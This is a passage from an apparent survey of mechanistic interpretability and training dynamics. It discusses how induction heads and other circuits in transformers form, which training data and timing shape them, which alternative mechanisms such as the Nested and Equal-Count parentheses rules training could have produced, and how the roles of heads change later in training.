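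The evidence for larger models is weaker. Chen and colleagues traced induction heads in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights to training samples but did not retrain the models, so nobody has tested whether those samples had the estimated effect. The samples with the largest estimated effects looked more abstract. They included lists of television episodes and tables of months and values, in which a template repeats and the details change.

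The method also needs a score for the mechanism, so someone must already know what the mechanism does. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to a simple fitted formula rather than an attention head. The formula uses a few labelled internal features to predict how likely a model is to refuse a request, and the paper estimates how each fine-tuning example changes that formula.

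### How much repetition is enough

If the head comes from a property of the data as a whole, we should be able to identify that property. Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula uses batch size and context size to predict when induction heads form, also studied which data produce them. They looked at repeated bigrams, pairs of neighbouring tokens that occur more than once in a sequence.

One experiment kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated bigram. More repetition made the prefix-matching score climb more steeply and end higher, but did not significantly change when the climb began. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated bigram. None formed in ordinary text either when the sequences were at most 16 tokens long, perhaps because such short sequences contain too few repetitions.

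Aoyama and colleagues then separated two aspects of repetition. When a token A has appeared in a text followed by a different token B, later occurrences of A are repeats. Frequency is the share of tokens that are such repeats, and reliability is how often B follows them. If "the cat" occurs early in a text, the next "the" counts towards frequency, and whether "cat" follows it counts towards reliability. They generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of real text, with chosen values of frequency and reliability, and trained 60 small models on different combinations.

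Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.5, but not when the two values were swapped, even though repeated bigrams made up 5% of the text in both cases. When a token A reappears, an induction head predicts that it will be followed by B, the token that followed it earlier. If that prediction is right only one time in ten, copying B is a poor strategy however often A reappears.

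The boundary between success and failure roughly followed a curve. For a frequency $F$, the reliability at which the best head reaches a predicted score of one half is

$$R = 0.156\, F^{-0.378}$$

B has to follow about 37% of the time if a tenth of the tokens offer an opportunity to copy, and about 89% of the time if only a hundredth do.

This is closer to a requirement than a list of samples is, because it describes a condition under which the mechanism forms and predicts that it will be absent otherwise. But repetition alone was not enough. In a third experiment, using fully artificial text, no head reached a high prefix-matching score if the next token was otherwise independent of the current one, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, though other measures did show some copying in such cases. Near the boundary, it also helped if a few tokens were much more common than the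 rest, as in natural language, and if tokens fell into categories.

Chen and colleagues found another sign that counting repeated bigrams doesn't capture everything that makes a training sample influential. They built a control set that matched the influential samples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area, and unpredictability. Adding the influential samples still had a stronger effect than adding the controls.

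### Removing the pattern

Removing repetition from the training data tests more directly whether repetition is the source of the head. Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning* using susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for language models. A susceptibility describes how a quantity measured on one component of a network responds to a small shift in the training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

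For an attention head $C$, the measure $\phi_C$ is the rise in loss when the sampler changes the weights of that head and keeps all others fixed. The susceptibility of the head to a token $y$ in the context $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss. It is much like a Bayesian influence function, with a measure of the head's structure in place of a test loss. It predicts how the measure would change if the training data contained slightly more cases of $y$ after $x$.

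Wang and Murfet used the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. It has 16 heads, so every token in the training text gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet looked for the main patterns in how these 16 numbers vary together from token to token. In the second strongest pattern, tokens that complete a repeated sequence had strongly negative values, which separated them from others such as word endings. For instance, in an article about the enzyme cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha, the tokens of the name were strongly negative only from its second appearance.

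They then trained new models from scratch and varied how much the loss on these tokens counted. Tokens with a value below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens above zero always got a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. They trained four models for each setting.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

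This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models formed induction heads even when training ignored 95% of the samples. Discarding a random 95% of the samples doesn't remove the pattern, because repeated bigrams are just as frequent and reliable in the remaining 5%. The head gets less training, but that training still rewards copying. Deleting the most influential tenth does make the data less repetitive, but ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, and evidently enough of them remained for the head to form.

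When Wang and Murfet removed the reward for copying wherever it was strong, in every sample and throughout training, the head hardly formed. Şahin and colleagues got a similar result when they removed most of this reward in a larger model. These experiments support a record entry that names repetition in the data as the source of the head. Experiments on individual samples support a different entry, which lists the samples as instances of that source, some of which speed up the head's formation more than others.

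This resembles Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal for datasets, in which each image is included to represent a described category, such as roundabouts. But engineers choose those categories in advance, while researchers discovered this one after the head had formed. No one chose to show a language model repetitive text so that it would learn to copy.

The re-weighting experiment has some weaknesses. Wang and Murfet chose the tokens with the help of a model that already had an induction circuit, so they could not have used this method to predict the circuit before such a model existed. None of their four settings ignored randomly chosen tokens, a control that Şahin and colleagues included. A weight of 0 also changed the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention affected more than induction. A susceptibility describes the response to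 a very small shift in the data, but a weight of 0 or 4 is a large shift. In a separate experiment with sequences of parentheses, one of their changes to the data worked through a different mechanism than they had intended.

### The same example at different times

A link from code to a requirement has no date, because the requirement supports the code for as long as both exist. An influence function applied to the finished network likewise gives each training example a single, undated score. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that an example can help the network learn something at one point in training and hinder it at another.

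The toy model is a deep linear network with two layers that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Because such networks learn the strongest patterns first, this one learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

While the network is learning what animals have in common, training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow", because the two share these features. Later, when the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, giving the same "dog" example more weight raises the loss on "sparrow", because the network now needs to learn how the two animals differ. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern using the Bayesian influence function, an exact calculation for linear networks, and retraining without "dog".

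They also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning "cat", and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The critical time for "sparrow" came earlier than for "cat", because a network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect peaks in influence during a transition. Suppose the posterior is moving from one region of weights to another, and has a share $\pi$ in the first. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ then has two parts, an average of the covariances within each region and an extra term

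$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the average losses on example $i$ in the two regions. If the differences are 2 and 1, the extra term is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly split and only 0.18 when nine tenths of it is in one region. The peak is highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so it could show which data distinguish the new solution from the old one. Lee and colleagues name the uncertain link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as the main gap in their account.

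Influence also changes as language models train. In the smallest Pythia model, learning opening brackets at first helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence between tokens in repeated sequences grew as the model learned induction.

Lee and colleagues tested how timing affects the formation of the induction head by giving induction tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps. They trained a model with three million parameters, using a different 500-step window in each run and keeping the initial parameters and the order of the data the same. Without the extra weight, the head formed at around step 7,000. When the extra weight came in the first 500 steps or from step 1,000 to 1,500, induction heads formed late or never became stable. From step 2,000 to 2,500, it made little difference. When it started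 at step 4,000 or 5,000, the head formed sooner, as early as step 5,000.

The influence measurements offer a partial explanation for why more practice at copying could prevent a model from learning to copy. Early in training, the losses on different induction tokens did not yet fall together, so learning one did not help with the others. Wang and Murfet gave similar tokens a weight of 4 from the start and still got induction heads earlier, but they kept the weight high throughout, so their models also had it during the later period when it helps. The two groups also chose their tokens differently, and Lee and colleagues report only one run for each window, so the early harm needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

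These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that influential samples are spread evenly through the data. They could replace those samples with others from earlier or later in the data, which shows that a repetitive sample's position in the dataset hardly matters. Lee and colleagues show that the point in training at which the network sees such a sample does matter. Tracing a learned mechanism to its training data therefore requires identifying both the samples and when the network trained on them.

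Some attribution methods follow all of training by adding up each example's contributions over many checkpoints. Lee and colleagues point out that contributions with opposite signs can cancel. The total for "dog" and "sparrow" might be near zero even though "dog" mattered at two stages. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that "dog" had no effect.

A trace with times is easier to keep if the software records it during training. *Traceprop* (2026) notes that the leading methods go through the training set again afterward, although training already computed and discarded the gradients they need. Its method stores a compressed version of each example's gradient as training produces it. This is closer to commenting a function while writing it than to reconstructing the comment later.

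### Influence through earlier heads

Mechanistic data attribution counts only a sample's direct effect on the weights of the chosen head. But an induction head depends on a previous-token head, so a sample might help the induction head indirectly by strengthening the earlier one. The calculation for the induction head misses this effect because it leaves out the previous-token head's weights.

The missing part could be large. Singh and colleagues found that a delay in any of three subcircuits can delay the whole circuit. If a model's previous-token heads were developing slowly, the samples that most sped up the induction head's formation might be ones that taught the model to attend to the previous token, and those samples could have low scores for the induction head itself.

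Chen and colleagues decided against the obvious remedy, adding up a sample's influence on every component along the path, because the sum would mix two effects. A sample can act on the previous-token head directly, or it can reward the induction head for copying and so create a gradient that flows back and improves the previous-token head. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods for splitting a network's computation into separate paths might help, but leave the problem to future work.

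A laboratory can calculate separate lists of the training samples that influenced the previous-token head and the induction head, and record that the induction head depends on the previous-token head. It cannot yet determine how much of a sample's effect on the induction head passed through the previous-token head.

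## Which other mechanisms could have been learned

A design record can list the alternatives that the designers rejected. A learned mechanism has no direct counterpart to this list, because one training run produces one network. The closest substitute is to find out which other mechanisms the same training could have produced, and what determined which one the network learned.

### Many solutions to one training problem

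Training could usually have produced many different mechanisms. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new examples of the kind they were trained on, even with the same architecture and data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, $x + y = 10$ has the solutions 5 and 5, 2 and 8, and infinitely many others, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one.

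Choices that make no difference to the ordinary test score, such as the random seed, can determine which solution training produces. D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models that differed only in such choices scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests with other kinds of input.

Underspecified models can each fail differently, whereas a more familiar flaw in training data makes models all fail in the same way. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the cancerous spots in the training photographs, every well-trained model will learn to use the ink and will fail on photographs without it.

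These tests compare behaviour, but a design record needs to name mechanisms. *You Are What You Eat* argues that such differences in behaviour come from different internal algorithms. To examine this closely, researchers need a task for which they know at least some of the possible algorithms.

### Two rules for parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correct. They chose the training strings so that either of two rules gave perfect answers. Equal-Count accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Nested also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

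| String | Equal-Count | Nested | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accept | Accept | Yes, as correct |
| `(())))` | Reject | Reject | Yes, as incorrect |
| `())(()` | Accept | Reject | No |

The last string has three opening and three closing parentheses, but two of its first three symbols are closing. Li and colleagues kept all strings of this type out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. They defined accuracy by the Nested rule, so a model that follows Nested scores 100% and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%.

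Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers and heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training. On the test strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Li and colleagues conclude that models fall into categories according to the rule they follow, but the categories are not sharply separated. Only three models rejected every test string, and only 53% of the models settled below 20% or above 80%.

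Some of the variation had identifiable causes. One-layer models never learned Nested, and two-layer models tended towards it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in models with one or three layers but Nested in those with two, so it did not push every model towards the same simple rule. The number of heads made no significant difference. But changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move a model's accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

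Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model can get the right question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, because they are the same "does". The two rules give different results for "The dog that does wait will move", where only the second rule gives "Will the dog that does wait move?" The models again split into two groups.

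Researchers can partly tell which rule a network has learned without using strings on which the rules disagree. Li and colleagues used only strings of the kinds in the training data to look for heads whose attention distinguishes the positions that break the Nested rule from the rest. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. The method missed about a third of the models that rejected that many. The network also may not use these heads to apply the rule. When Li and colleagues made all the heads in a model spread their attention evenly, models with the most common type of these heads got better at rejecting the test strings.

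An engineer could therefore write "Nested" in the record and list "Equal-Count" under rejected alternatives. But the seed may be the only reason a particular network learned one rule rather than the other. A more informative reason would have to explain why one rule is more common across many runs.

### The odds between equally good solutions

Singular learning theory offers such a reason. In the free energy formula, two solutions with the same loss differ only in the complexity penalty, which depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC). The odds between them in the Bayesian posterior, leaving out smaller terms, are then

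$$\frac{P(\text{Nested})}{P(\text{Equal-Count})} = n^{\lambda_{\text{EC}} - \lambda_{\text{N}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and the two $\lambda$s are the LLCs of the two solutions. If the LLC of Nested is lower by 0.5, the odds in its favour are 10 to 1 with 100 examples and 100 to 1 with 10,000. More data strengthens the preference for the simpler solution even though it never contradicts the other one.

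Taken literally, the formula makes one rule much more likely than the other unless their LLCs are very close. With 200,000 strings in the training set, a difference of only about 0.06 would produce a two-to-one split. Yet training runs do split between the rules, so either the two solutions are almost equally complex, or the terms the formula omits matter, or gradient descent does not follow these odds. Wang and Murfet, who tested the theory on this task, describe the assumption that training finds the solutions favoured by the posterior as a hypothesis with some support.

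The theory may still predict the direction of a change. The LLC of a solution depends on the training data, even when the solution fits all of that data perfectly. Adding strings that both rules classify the same way should therefore be able to influence which rule a model learns.

### Steering the choice

To find suitable strings, Wang and Murfet took three models that mostly followed Nested and three that mostly followed Equal-Count. They calculated each model's susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. A susceptibility predicts how the model's LLC would respond if a given string had slightly more weight in training. They then looked at the strings for which the two groups' susceptibilities differed most.

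Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses tend to outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Nested and Equal-Count both reject these strings. Wang and Murfet expected Nested to become more complex with more almost-nested strings, and Equal-Count with more almost-equal strings.

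They generated about 19,000 strings of each type and made two new training sets by replacing some of the original incorrect strings with several copies of the generated ones. They trained 100 models on each new set and 100 on the original data, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the test strings | Planned change in LLC | Measured change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
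| Original | 0.310 | None | None |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, most of all for Nested |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, and the LLCs changed as planned. With more almost-equal strings, more models learned Nested, which was also the aim, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell when it was meant to rise. Nested became more common because the new data made it simpler.

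Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for susceptibilities to predict its effect. Another possible reason is that the two types of string differ in how clearly they break the Nested rule. An almost-nested string breaks it only in the last two symbols, while `))(())` breaks it from the first, which may make that string easy for a Nested model to reject. Both types are equally close to satisfying Equal-Count, because in each the counts differ by two.

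Suppose a laboratory had wanted Nested models and recorded the second change with the note "added almost-equal strings to make Equal-Count more complex". The retrained models would have seemed to confirm the note, since more of them followed Nested, but the note would still be wrong. Someone who relied on it to discourage Equal-Count in another task, where Nested was not the competing solution, might find that the same strings did nothing. Wang and Murfet discovered the discrepancy because they measured the LLCs separately from the outcome. A record of a training decision should likewise list the intended effect on the mechanism, the measured effect and the resulting behaviour separately.

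The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of strings changed how often models learned each rule, but weaker evidence that it did so through the LLC. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs on 15 models that Li and colleagues had already trained, not during the new runs. They also did not train models on a comparison set with repeated copies of random incorrect strings, so repetition itself may have contributed.

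### Solutions that training abandons

A single training history can contain an alternative mechanism if the network learns one mechanism and later replaces it with another. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their transformers had to work out a hidden rule from examples in the input, as in Hoogland and colleagues' regression task. Each run drew its hidden rules from a fixed list, and the length of the list varied between runs, from 1 rule to 32,768.

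Two methods work well for this task. Ridge regression estimates the rule from the examples in the input and works for any rule. The memorising method stores the listed rules and averages them, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples well.

A simplified version shows the difference. Suppose a rule is just a number to multiply the input by, the list contains only 2 and −1, and the answers are as noisy as in the experiment. The model sees one example, with an input of 1.

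| True multiplier | Answer in the example | Ridge estimate | Memorising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (on the list) | 2 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1 (not on the list) | 1 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Memorising is more accurate in training, where every rule is on the list, but fails badly on a new rule.

When the list had between 16 and 128 rules, the transformers first came to behave like ridge regression and later switched to memorising. Their loss on new rules fell and then rose. With only a few rules, they went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, they ended up close to ridge regression and stayed there.

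Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity. A short list is easy to memorise, so memorising is both simpler and more accurate than the general method. As the list grows, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks. At intermediate lengths, the general method offers the better trade-off early in training, and the more accurate memorising method replaces it later. Their LLC estimates roughly agree with this explanation. The LLC of the memorising models rose with the length of the list and overtook that of ridge regression at about the length where the temporary solution began to appear. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising beyond 32 rules, perhaps because the transformers memorised longer lists only approximately.

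The theory also predicts that transformers will always memorise eventually, since memorising is always at least slightly more accurate in training. With long lists, this never happened. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the transformers were too small, trained too briefly, or lost their ability to change, or whether gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning here.

With 64 rules on the list, the history comes close to a record of a rejected alternative. The early checkpoints contain the general method, and the training loss shows how much the loss fell when the network dropped it. An engineer who needed the model to handle new rules would have kept the general method. With thousands of rules, the history shows only ridge regression, so a reader would not learn from it that memorising was possible or would have had a lower loss.

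The replacement can also go the other way, as in grokking. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the LLC determines which of the two solutions the posterior prefers, while the details of the optimisation determine when training moves from one to the other. A design record's entry for an abandoned solution would need to explain both the preference and the timing.

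### Repeating the run

Researchers have to train again with something changed to find alternatives that never appear in one training history. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) did this for previous-token heads, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each size.

In models of all sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve over training steps accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions in the network varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the rest of the network does with the information.

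Every seed in these results produced a previous-token head, so the explanation for why the model has one at all must come from something the runs share, such as the architecture or the data. If a maintainer asks why the function sits in one particular head, there may be no better answer than the seed. Singh and colleagues likewise found that any of eight heads could take on the induction task.

Changing the random seed reveals only some of the mechanisms a network could have learned. The induction head seems almost inevitable across seeds, yet it hardly forms when researchers change the training data so that copying no longer helps prediction. A list of alternatives therefore has to state what the researchers varied, because finding no alternative means little without that information.

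Such lists are practical for small models. Training the parentheses models took Li and colleagues about 25 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Training a large language model a hundred times would be far too expensive, so its developers may have to rely on lists from smaller models, without knowing whether the larger one could have learned the same mechanisms.

### Options missing from the list

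Even many training runs reveal only the alternatives that researchers can recognise. Li and colleagues designed their task around two rules, but when they grouped the models by their answers to the test strings, they found a third group of 18 models that accepted any string beginning with an opening parenthesis. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the models with those settings.

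These models scored about 55% on the test strings because about 55% of the strings began with a closing parenthesis. Someone who saw only the score might have taken them for a mixture of Equal-Count and Nested. They could not have relied on the first symbol for ordinary strings, because they would then have accepted half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived and that the models suppress it only on familiar strings.

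Li and colleagues found the third rule because it disagreed with the other two on the test strings. They would have counted a model as Nested if it followed Nested on strings of up to 40 symbols, the longest in the experiment, and a different rule on longer ones.

A network can also follow a known rule by an unexpected method. Programmers usually check brackets with a stack, a list from which the program always removes the newest item first, and earlier researchers had reported attention patterns that resemble one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found that transformers trained on bracket languages typically had no such pattern, even when they performed almost perfectly. The paper also shows theoretically that attention spread evenly over the string can be enough for the task. Someone who listed possible methods by thinking about how a programmer would check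 brackets could easily have missed this one.

Researchers can list alternative mechanisms in bulk only for very simple systems. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) compares 38,019 different finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. All of them correctly identified which strings in a finite test set contained an A or a 0. Some sent accepted and rejected strings along entirely separate paths through their states, while in others the paths overlapped. No comparable catalogue exists for a transformer, so its record can list only the alternatives that formed in some training run and that researchers could detect.

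## Whether the history still fits the finished model

A design record also has to state what each part is for now. A code comment goes out of date when somebody changes the code without updating the comment. An account of how a mechanism formed can go out of date too, because training continues afterward. Pythia 1B had an induction circuit by about 6 billion tokens and then trained on another 294 billion, which may have changed what the circuit's heads do.

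### Kept roles, vestiges, changes of function and by-products

A structure can keep the role it had when it formed, exchange it for another (a change of function), or lose it and become a vestige, which Naomi Saphra compares to the human tailbone in an essay in The Gradient. A structure that never had a role is a by-product of training. *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg* calls by-products spandrels, the biologists' word, and mentions the human chin as a proposed example.

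Researchers can tell most of these cases apart by ablating the structure, which means replacing its output with zero or an average value. They have to do this at two checkpoints, one soon after the structure formed and one at the end of training, and test several abilities each time.

| Case | Early ablation | Late ablation | Candidate in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept role | Harms an ability | Harms the same ability | The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B |
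| Vestige | Harms an ability | Harms nothing | Induction heads that became attention sinks |
| Change of function | Harms one ability | Harms a different ability | Induction heads that came to encode the task in a prompt |
| By-product | Harms nothing | Harms nothing | Weak prefix matching in untrained heads |

Ablation can mislead when heads are entangled or redundant. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that circuits spread into redundant copies late in training, so ablating a single head reveals less. Destroying an ability required removing one or two parts at once in small or early models, and three in large or late ones. Before calling a head a vestige, researchers should therefore remove it together with any heads that might do the same job.

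By-products are the hardest to confirm, because a structure that does nothing in use may still have helped the network learn. To rule that out, researchers would also have to suppress the structure from the start of training and find that the network learns just as well. Syntactic attention is not a by-product by this test, because suppressing it left the network with poor grammar. Weak prefix matching is a better candidate. Şahin and colleagues saw it in untrained heads as soon as they supplied information about previous tokens, before training could have given those heads a role.

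### Turnover in the induction circuit

Xu dated the formation of induction heads in three models and also checked whether the same heads made up the circuit at the end of training. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If five heads qualify at formation and four at the end, with two in both sets, there are seven different heads in total and the index is 2/7, or about 0.29. Identical sets would have an index of 1.

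The index was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu made the threshold for an induction head stricter or looser. In OLMo, heads only joined the circuit, while in Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also dropped out. The two strongest induction heads in OLMoE had selectivities of 165 and 156 when the circuit formed, which later fell to 3 and 1. Someone who traced only the final heads back through the checkpoints would have missed them. By contrast, no head that became an attention sink ever stopped being one.

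A head that loses its attention pattern may still matter to the circuit. To test this, Xu removed heads and measured how often the model correctly predicted the repeated token in random sequences.

| Heads removed from the finished model | Attention pattern at the end | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three former induction heads in Pythia | Attention sink | +0.3 |
| One former induction head in OLMoE | Attention sink | −0.3 |
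| Another former induction head in OLMoE | Duplicate-token | −3.1 |
| An OLMoE head that was never an induction head | Duplicate-token | −3.2 |

At formation, removing the three Pythia heads lowered performance by 10.2 points. By the end of training, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers. They are vestigial for induction, but Xu did not test whether they had become useful for something else.

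A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token. In "the cat slept and then the", it attends from the second "the" to the first, while an induction head attends to "cat". Losses of about 3 points are large here, because the finished models got only 4 to 5% of these predictions right to begin with. This low baseline also makes the measurement noisy, so Xu compared each result with several random sets of heads.

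Xu argues that the former induction head took on a different job in the same circuit, finding the earlier occurrence. This is plausible, but the usual two-head circuit has no separate step for this job, because matching a query to a key already finds the right place. The ablation shows that copying in OLMoE depends on the head, but not what the head contributes.

An engineer who used the selectivity score to decide which heads to remove would therefore get a misleading list. At an early checkpoint, the list would include heads that later become sinks. At the end of training, it would omit duplicate-token heads that the model still needs for copying. It is unclear how common each outcome is, because Xu had one training run per model and induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE.

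### The same algorithm in different heads

If the heads change but the model can still copy, perhaps the history describes the algorithm rather than the heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

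The finished circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the end of the sentence. There, name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

In the model with 160 million weights, the heads that did these jobs changed. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable.

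To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues altered the output of one group of heads only along its route to the next group. They divided the resulting effect on the answer by the effect of altering all the input to that next group. A high ratio means the link carries most of the relevant information. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The ratios did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

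For this task, a history of the algorithm would have stayed accurate longer than a history of any one head. Tigges and colleagues caution that more complex tasks may allow more algorithms and so behave differently. They also started measuring only once every type of head was in place, so their results don't cover how the model handled the task before that.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked at that earlier period in *Copying Before Suppression*. At step 2,000, the 160-million-weight Pythia model ranked the correct name above the repeated one only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name, while the head that later did most to suppress it gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention, compared with 93% at the end of training.

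Dahiya and Blondin then disrupted the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the logit of the correct name, relative to the repeated one, by about 0.9 at step 2,000, but lowered it by about 4.1 in the finished model. The information stored at that position had hurt the model's predictions at step 2,000, but the finished model depended on it.

They also copied the finished suppressing head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences, and 41% and 68% in two larger models. So the missing head explains a good part of the early failure. An account that stopped at step 2,000 would correctly describe the early model, which copies the wrong name, but it would describe the finished model poorly.

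### Neurons that outlast their heads

Components smaller than an attention head can also have a training history. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They followed one model with a billion weights and ten training runs of a smaller one.

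The models learned this within about 2,000 of their 143,000 steps, and the larger one was still above 90% accuracy at the end. But none of the eleven models had the same three most important heads at the end as at step 2,000. In the larger model, two heads in the last layer at first carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important.

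Many of the neurons that supply this information stayed the same. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons at the subject's position that accounted for at least half of the effect. At step 18,000 the set had 21 neurons, and 18 of them were still in it at the end. These neurons kept much the same function but now fed a different head. In a design record, the entry for their present purpose would still be right, but the table of dependencies would be wrong.

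### Induction heads that take on a new role

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a possible change of function. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task a prompt demonstrates. For example, if a prompt lists words with their opposites, such a head's output encodes something like "give the opposite". Adding that output to the model's computation can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

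In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider a rival explanation, in which the heads do both jobs at once and their induction scores fall because their attention is spread across more tasks. They find this harder to reconcile with their ablations, in which removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of harm. They ablated only finished models, so their evidence for what the heads did earlier in training is the heads' attention pattern. They propose removing induction heads during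 training to see whether function-vector heads still form. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with little reward for copying, and their results suggest that strong induction heads, at least, are not necessary for learning tasks from examples.

In the ablations of models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks demonstrated by examples about as little as removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues, however, use "in-context learning" to mean the improvement in predictions as a text gets longer. In all but the smallest models, removing those same induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did. An entry that says induction heads "support in-context learning" is therefore correct in Olsson and colleagues' sense, but mostly wrong if the term means learning a task from examples.

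### When in-context learning fades

A model can also lose a whole ability after learning it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied this with handwritten characters whose labels a model could either look up in the input or recall from memory. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, when lookup was still improving. When training ran for up to 50 million steps, lookup peaked and then faded. The training loss kept falling during this decline, so it did not reveal that the models were losing the ability.

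In their 2025 follow-up, Singh and colleagues tried to locate the switch between the two strategies within the two-layer model. They took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced the second-layer weights with the final ones. This hardly changed the behaviour of any checkpoint from after the initial learning phase, including those that still relied on lookup. When they instead fixed the first layer at its state in one checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing after that checkpoint.

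The switch from lookup to memory therefore took place in the first layer, whose heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The induction heads in the second layer stayed nearly the same but became part of a different strategy. Similarly, a software function's purpose can change when other code starts calling it differently, even if nobody edits the function. Comparing a head's weights at two checkpoints would miss this kind of change in its role.

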